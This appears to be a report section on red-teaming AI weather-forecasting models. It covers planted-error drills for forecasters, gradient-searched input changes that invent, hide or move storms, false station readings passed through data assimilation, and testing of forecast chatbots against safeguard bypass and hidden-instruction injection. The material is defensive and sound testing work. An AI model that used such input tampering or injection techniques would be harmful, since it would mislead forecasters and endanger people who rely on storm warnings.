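Uncertainty displays help if the ensemble's spread is wider when the forecast is worse. A forecaster who sees tracks scattered over 400 kilometres has a reason to check other sources. But if all the members share an error, as in FourCastNet's forecasts of Hurricane Lee after training without strong storms, the display can make a wrong forecast look certain. Testers could show the same wrong track to some forecasters with a narrow spread and to others with a wide one. If forecasters follow the track much more often when the spread is narrow, the display is making shared errors more dangerous.

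Forecasters ask for practice, and at least half of those surveyed by Cains and colleagues considered it essential to know how guidance fails. Germany's weather service gave its forecasters an extended trial of its AI model before putting it into operation. *AICON* (2026) describes how the forecasters compared it with other models almost daily, mostly for forecasts up to three days ahead, to learn how it behaved and build trust in it. They judged its rain forecasts as good as those of the physics-based ICON, although in a few extreme cases the AI model, like other models, underestimated the heaviest rain. The evaluation was subjective and did not measure how much forecasters relied on the model.

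Ordinary practice may include no serious failures. If a model fails badly in 2 per cent of cases, a forecaster who works through 30 has a 55 per cent chance of seeing none (0.98³⁰). Training should therefore deliberately include failures, then tell forecasters the model's true failure rate so that they don't overestimate how often it fails. Testers should then measure both rates on new cases, because forecasters could score well on the old ones just by remembering them.

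### Running the drill fairly

Planted errors should not be used during a live shift, where a false forecast could reach the public or delay a real warning. The drill needs computers with no connection to the systems that issue warnings, and every false map should have a permanent label in its file in case it leaks. Forecasters on duty shouldn't take part, because a real storm might need their attention.

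Testers should tell participants in advance that some guidance will be wrong, but not which. The warning probably makes participants more suspicious than usual, but it is still worth giving because forecasters who discovered a secret test might begin to doubt genuine guidance. At the end, the testers should explain what evidence could have exposed each planted error. Some past cases involved deaths, and a participant may have been on duty at the time, so anyone should be able to skip a case without giving a reason.

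Employers should see results for the group, not for named individuals. Ten errors per person are too few to judge anyone fairly, and a forecaster who expected to be disciplined for following wrong guidance could avoid this by rejecting nearly all guidance. Some forecasters interviewed by Wirz and colleagues feared that AI would replace them, so the service should state in writing, before anyone agrees to take part, whether it may use the results to decide on staffing.

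## Which chatbot practices carry over, and what a test programme would contain

A simulated shift tests only the last step between an observation and a warning. To test the whole chain, a weather service can organise much of the work as chatbot red teams do, but it needs different inputs, different ways of judging the output and often different repairs.

| Practice | With a chatbot | With a weather model | Carries over? |
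|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might misuse the model, and how | The same, plus accidents and routine changes | Yes |
| Outside testers | See the safeguards at work | See the weights, raw observations and data assimilation | Yes |
| Automated search | AI models write and revise prompts | Gradients, and combinations of missing instruments | Yes |
| Retesting | After a change to the model or its safeguards | Also after a change to the analysis or an instrument | Yes |
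| Private disclosure | To the company that runs the model | To developers, weather services and data suppliers | Yes |
| Prompt | Text | A physical state of the atmosphere | Needs rebuilding |
| Grader | A person or AI model with a written policy | Later observations, or a physics-based model | Needs rebuilding |
| Success rate | Share of attacks that work | Loss of skill, or loss to somebody's decision | Needs rebuilding |
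| Refusal | The model declines a request | A warning that the input lies outside the model's range | Needs rebuilding |
| Fix | Retraining or a filter | Often a change in the data supply | Needs rebuilding |

### Practices that carry over

A written threat model keeps testers from attacking only the easiest targets. At the moment those are models with published weights, since a researcher with one processor can compute a false hurricane track in minutes. False readings that enter before data assimilation are closer to what a real attacker or a faulty instrument would produce. Testing them takes far more computing and cooperation, and the published attacks on GenCast, GraphCast and FourCastNet all bypassed assimilation. By listing each failure with its cause and point of entry, testers can find such gaps before they spend their budget.

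Outside testers need deep access for the same reason. OpenAI let outside firms see which stage of its safeguards had blocked a request. A weather service could similarly show testers which readings its assimilation system rejected and how much weight it gave to the rest. The testers could then find out whether false readings from one satellite can produce the false analysis an attack requires. For climate emulators, Ullrich and colleagues want a trusted independent organisation to check and collate test results, partly so that developers can't report only the measures on which their models do well.

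Automated search suits weather models even better than chatbots, because testers can use gradients to find the most damaging change. Data assimilation takes the most computation, so testers can search with the AI model alone and then run only the worst cases, perhaps 20, through the full system. At a minute per forecast, testing 1,000 candidate changes takes about 17 hours on one processor. If assimilation weakens most of the 20 worst cases, that suggests the attack would be harder in practice than the search alone implied.

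OpenAI also reruns old attacks to see whether old weaknesses have returned. A weather service should likewise keep every case in which its model failed. It should record how to recreate each case, such as which stations read too high and by how much, because an upgraded assimilation system would turn the same readings into a different analysis. It should also run a new round of tests after each assimilation upgrade, since AIFS forecasts got worse with the Cycle 50r1 analyses although nobody had changed AIFS.

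### Practices that need rebuilding

Any text that a chatbot tester types is a fair test, because any user could type it too. A weather model's input describes the entire atmosphere in fifty million numbers, and most combinations of those numbers are physically impossible. If a model fails on an impossible input, such as a North Sea at 90 °C, nobody needs to act on it. Testers should therefore record how each input could arise, for example from readings that a real instrument could send or from a storm that a physics-based model can produce.

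Unrealistic starting states are still useful when theory predicts what should happen next. Ullrich and colleagues started an AI model called SFNO from an atmosphere that was the same at every longitude. The model produced large-scale waves much as expected, but the outlines of continents and mountains appeared in the output immediately, because every state in its training data came from the real Earth. Such a test can show what a model has learned, but its result shouldn't be included in an estimate of how often forecasts will fail.

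Grading can be as fast as with a chatbot when testers use past cases, because the observations already exist. For live forecasts and invented states, testers need to grade provisionally against a physics-based model, and these grades become less reliable as AI models improve. Suppose that out of 1,000 yes-or-no storm forecasts, the AI model gets 20 wrong and the physics-based model gets 100 wrong, and their errors are independent. The two disagree in 116 cases, and the AI model is wrong in only 18 of them. Testers who counted every disagreement as an AI failure would report almost six times as many failures as the actual 20. They should correct the provisional grades when observations arrive, and report separately any case that can't be checked against observations in time, such as a climate emulator's rainfall in 2080.

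Chatbot testers usually record an attack as a success or a failure. A forecast can be slightly or disastrously wrong, so weather testers need to measure how much skill it lost, or how much more a user such as the builder would have paid. They also need to test attacks over time, because an attacker can try a hundred times to get one bad answer from a chatbot, but faking a hurricane means altering several forecasts in a row. If results were independent, an attack that works on 65 per cent of forecasts would work on four in a row only 18 per cent of the time. They probably aren't independent, since an attack that works on a storm this morning may well work on the same storm tonight, so testers need to run whole sequences of forecasts.

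A chatbot can decline a request, but a weather model returns a map for almost any input. The nearest equivalent to a refusal is a warning that the input lies outside the conditions the model can handle. *Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), which Eviden produced for developers of AI forecasting systems, recommends statistical monitoring of live input for shifts away from those conditions.

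The warning has to respond to unusual patterns, because a rule based on record values would be triggered by ordinary weather. The training record has about 64,000 states, so even in a stable climate, any one value in a new state has roughly a 2 in 64,000 chance of being the highest or lowest so far. Each state has close to fifty million values, so about 1,500 of them would normally break a record. Testers should count needless warnings, just as chatbot testers count needless refusals. The service should still issue the forecast along with the warning, because people need a forecast most when the weather is unprecedented.

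An AI company can usually repair a chatbot itself. Fixing a weather model's failure may mean adding a second source for a critical reading, or giving less weight to stations that share an instrument. Mahendran and colleagues conclude that the practical protections are mostly procedures for securing the data. A weather service can't carry out all of these itself. For example, it can't repair another country's satellite. The red team should therefore name the organisation that can fix each problem, repeat the test after the repair, and check that the repair hasn't made forecasts worse on ordinary days.

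### Chatbots that present forecasts

Some organisations are adding chatbot interfaces to their forecasts. Eviden's *Adoption of Ethical Principles for Machine Learning in the Meteorological Domain* describes several in development, including one from Destination Earth to help people use its data. Such a chatbot still needs all the ordinary chatbot tests, including attempts to bypass its safeguards and to manipulate it with instructions hidden in the documents it reads.

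Testers should also check that the chatbot's answers match the forecast. If the weather model gives a 30 per cent chance of a storm and the chatbot tells the builder not to expect one, the builder loses as much as if the forecast had been false. This error is easy to grade because the tester has both the forecast and the reply. Testers should use ambiguous place names and vague dates such as "this weekend" in their questions, and sometimes withhold the forecast to see whether the chatbot invents one.

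### Open weights and disclosure

Published weights help testers more than attackers, because testers can learn a great deal from the weights alone, while an attacker also needs a way to change the input. Mahendran and colleagues similarly argue that publishing attack methods isn't a problem in itself, because an attacker would usually still need a security breach. They also warn that tools for explaining forecasts can help attackers, who might change a forecast while leaving its explanation the same. A forecaster who relied on the explanation would then not notice the change.

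Withdrawing weights that people have already downloaded would achieve little. A service could instead publish one version of its model and keep the fine-tuned version it runs every day private. The protection this gives depends on how often attacks computed on the public version also work on the private one, which a red team inside the service could measure. If nine in ten still work, the service loses outside scrutiny for almost no protection, but if only one in ten does, the protection might be worth that loss. Until somebody has done this test, openness seems the better policy for a public weather service, because most of the likely failures involve no attacker and outsiders can help find them. The case for secrecy is stronger for the exact limits of the input checks, which outside testers can work with under a confidentiality agreement.

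Imgrund and colleagues reported their attack to GenCast's developers. Telling the developer is often enough with a chatbot, because the company can update the version everyone uses. But copies of an open weather model may be running at organisations the developer has never heard of. Schmidt and colleagues recommend in their guidelines that developers keep a list of which organisations use their models and which version each one runs. A red team could use such a list to warn those organisations before publishing an attack.

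How long to wait before publishing depends on the finding. A working method for hiding a storm from forecasts should stay private until weather services have had time to respond. But if a model predicts temperatures that are too low over Russia after an upgrade, that should be published at once, because forecasters need to know and the information is of little use to an attacker.

### A programme for one weather model

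Suppose a weather service runs an AI model every day alongside a physics-based one and uses both to prepare storm warnings. Its programme could look like this:

| Test | Testers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Physical checks, such as negative amounts of water vapour or disturbances that travel faster than sound | Developers, automatically | Every new version |
| The same small bias at 10, 30 and 100 stations, passed through data assimilation | Assimilation and security staff, with an outside team | Every year, and after each assimilation upgrade |
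| Computed changes that invent, hide or move a storm | Outside researchers with the weights | Every new version |
| Missing instruments, singly and in groups | Specialists in observations | Every new version, and when a major instrument fails |
| New analyses fed to the existing model | Every organisation that runs a copy | Before each upgrade to the analysis |
| Record-breaking weather, scored separately | A verification team independent of the developers | After each season |
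| Simulated shifts with planted errors | Off-duty forecasters, under outside supervision | Every year, and when a new model comes into use |

The service should set its pass marks before it sees any results. It could choose three kinds of user, for whom protection costs 2, 10 and 60 per cent of their possible loss, and decide how much more each may lose when the model's input is missing or false. If it chose the users afterwards, it could nearly always find one for whom the model did well. It should also set pass marks for each region. Schmidt and colleagues recommend regional testing on grounds of fairness, and it would also catch faults that are hard to see in wider averages, such as GraphCast's cold bias over Russia.

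Somebody outside the development team needs the authority to delay a release, and needs the results early enough to use it. Before ECMWF's next analysis upgrade, for example, a red team could insist on prototype data from a full winter and a full summer, because a shortage of winter data probably caused the Arctic errors in AIFS v2.

A small national service that downloads its AI model can't do all of this, particularly if it has no assimilation system. It can still test the model on new analyses before they go live, score its forecasts of record-breaking weather in its own country and run simulated shifts. It would depend on the model's developers or a larger centre for the other test results, so they should publish what they found and which version they tested.

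### What a clean result can prove

Many tests will end without a failure, and people can easily read too much into that. If the trials are independent and the model fails at a rate p, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent limit is the failure rate at which this chance is down to 5 per cent:

limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
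|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6.

A concealed storm costs the builder 90,000 dollars more than one with a correct warning. After 20 storms without a failure, the concealment rate could still be 1 per cent, which would cost the builder an average of 900 dollars per storm, or 14 per cent, which would cost about 12,500.

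Testers may have only 20 cases of the most dangerous weather. The world has five to seven Category 5 storms a year, so a model whose training data ended in 2022 can be tested on only about 20 to 28 later ones. Collecting 300 would take 43 to 60 years, and the service would have replaced the model long before then.

Testers can't get round this by using many forecasts of each storm. If a model misjudges a hurricane on Monday morning, it will often misjudge it on Monday evening too. Survey statisticians have a formula for such clusters, where *m* is the number of forecasts per storm and r is the correlation between their results:

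effective number of trials = total forecasts ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With 15 forecasts for each of 20 storms and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 forecasts carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. The limit is then nearly 8 per cent rather than 1 per cent. The formula is only a rough guide when no failures have occurred, but using it is much safer than treating all 300 forecasts as independent.

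Physics-based models can supply thousands of simulated storms, but a low failure rate on those applies to the real atmosphere only as far as the simulation is realistic. The calculation also requires cases picked at random from the kind of weather the testers want to describe, so it doesn't apply to an automated search, which looks for bad cases on purpose. Such a search can prove that a failure exists, but reveals little about how often it would occur in daily use. If it finds nothing, the method may have been too weak, as the older attacks on GenCast were. A programme needs both random trials and searches, and should report their results separately.

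### When to stop using the model

A service should decide in advance what would make it stop using its AI model, because there will be no time to debate this during a storm. Stopping can also do harm, since the AI model is often more accurate than the physics-based model. Suppose it normally saves the builder 900 dollars per storm by comparison. An extra 1 per cent chance of failing to forecast the storm would cancel that saving. The service would therefore need about 300 independent trials without a failure to rule out a problem big enough to justify stopping.

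It can also stop for one purpose only, such as hurricane intensity, and keep using the model for tracks.

A weather service can use recent failures to decide when to stop using a model. Suppose the model normally fails on 2 per cent of storm forecasts, and the service will stop using it after four failures in 50 independent cases. This rule has about a 2 per cent chance of stopping a model that is working normally, and about a 75 per cent chance of stopping one whose failure rate has risen to 10 per cent. A service that checks the latest 50 cases every week will get more false stops over a year, and should allow for this when it sets the limit.

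The service is also justified in stopping without a count if an instrument fails and earlier tests showed that the AI model does badly without it, or if staff confirm that somebody has tampered with readings used in the analysis. After tampering, the service needs forecasts that start from another centre's analysis, because its own physics-based model probably used the same false readings.

A fallback also has to be kept in working order. Schmidt and colleagues recommend procedures for keeping forecasts available when input data are missing. A service that retires its physics-based model to save money, or whose forecasters no longer practise with it, may have no usable fallback. When the service thinks it has fixed the problem that made it stop using the AI model, it should rerun the case that revealed the problem and some new cases of the same kind before relying on the model again.

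### What law and guidance require

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to conduct and document adversarial testing of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models that can do many different tasks. The requirement does not cover weather models. *Recital 114* adds that testing should happen particularly before a model's first release, and that the testers can be internal or independent.

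Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained only for weather or other physical systems doesn't count, even if its training took ten times as many operations. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But if the Commission's view holds, the law might require adversarial testing of the language model in a weather chatbot but not of the forecast model behind it.

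The Act also lists high-risk uses, which carry stricter duties. The list doesn't name weather forecasting, but a forecasting tool can still fall under it, depending on what the tool is for. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, covers emergency dispatch, and the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* covers water, roads and energy.

| System | High-risk in the Commission's draft? |
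|---|---|
| General forecasting of possible disasters, including weather monitoring and wildfire spread | No |
| Wildfire tool that predicts spread and also sends out crews or recommends where to send them | Yes |
| Tool that interprets weather risks so that crews can move into position early, with analysts and a commander making the decision | On the list but exempt |
| Water-level data linked to the control of locks when there is a risk of flooding | Yes |
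| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No |
| Forecast of imbalances in the electricity grid | No |

In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead the people who run the grid and affect its stability, but sees no direct link to harm. Under the draft, a system that only informs or supports people doesn't count as a safety component of critical infrastructure. Most weather forecasts would fall outside the category for the same reason, because they usually do harm through somebody's decision.

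The draft also treats linked AI systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision. The high-risk rules might therefore not apply to a weather model when it produces public forecasts, but apply once a fire service builds it into a dispatch tool. The tool's developer would then need to know how the weather model fails, which is a practical reason for weather services to publish their test results.

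None of this is in force yet for the uses on the list. The consultation on the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* has an end date of 23 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment to the Act has postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems will then need measures against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs, but the Act doesn't require red-teaming to test those measures.

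Voluntary guidance goes only a little further. Mahendran and colleagues recommend red-teaming in their white paper, but define it in two sentences and describe no test. Schmidt and colleagues grade their recommendations as "must", "should" or "could". They say developers must compare a new model with real-world data and physics-based forecasts, and must publish release notes that explain the known effects of any change. Developers should also monitor live input for signs of an attack. Red-teaming appears three times, always as a "could", and two of those entries concern infrastructure security rather than the model's forecasts.

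The US standards institute NIST has a more detailed guide to attacks, which, according to Mahendran and colleagues, classifies them separately by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the type of data and the stage of a model's life. There are few standard benchmarks for poisoned data or manipulated inputs, so evaluators have to rely on red-teaming and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system). A weather service could use NIST's categories for the deliberate attacks in its threat model, but it would have to add failed satellites, software upgrades and unprecedented storms itself.

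Weather services may themselves produce more specific guidance. EUMETNET, a network of 33 European weather organisations, set up a working group on AI ethics at the end of 2025, according to Eviden. Destination Earth expects the white papers and the developer guidelines to contribute to that group's work. The group could start by requiring a few tests that are now only suggested. A good first choice would be running the existing model on new analyses before an upgrade, because this takes little effort and has already caught a real problem.

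### Whether this is just model verification

Meteorologists could fairly object that much of this programme already exists under another name. They score forecasts every day and withhold observations to measure how much each kind contributes to forecasts. Climate modellers have compared their models in shared experiments since the early 1980s, and Ullrich and colleagues suggest many further tests for AI models, from sanity checks to artificial storms. During its normal preparations for the Cycle 50r1 upgrade, ECMWF found that the upgrade would make AIFS less accurate.

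The objection holds for many of the individual tests, and a service that already runs them has no reason to rename them. But verification mostly measures how well a model does on average, and nobody is assigned to find the cases it handles worst. This is why a version of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical storms could still get good standard scores. Verification also rarely covers tampering with the observations, or what a forecaster will do with a wrong map.

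Developers can also tune a model to do well on a fixed set of tests, which Ullrich and colleagues call metric hacking. They think the problem matters little when developers have to report every measure, because improving all of them together is nearly impossible without making the model better. This argument is persuasive for average scores but less so for rare failures, because a model can improve on every published measure and still miss a kind of storm that none of them covers. A red team can choose new cases after the developers have finished the model, and should keep part of its time for tests that aren't on any list.

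The name "red team" makes people think of hackers, so a service might spend most of its budget on elaborate satellite attacks and never check what happens when a data link fails. The service can reduce that risk by dividing the budget according to the threat model before testing starts.
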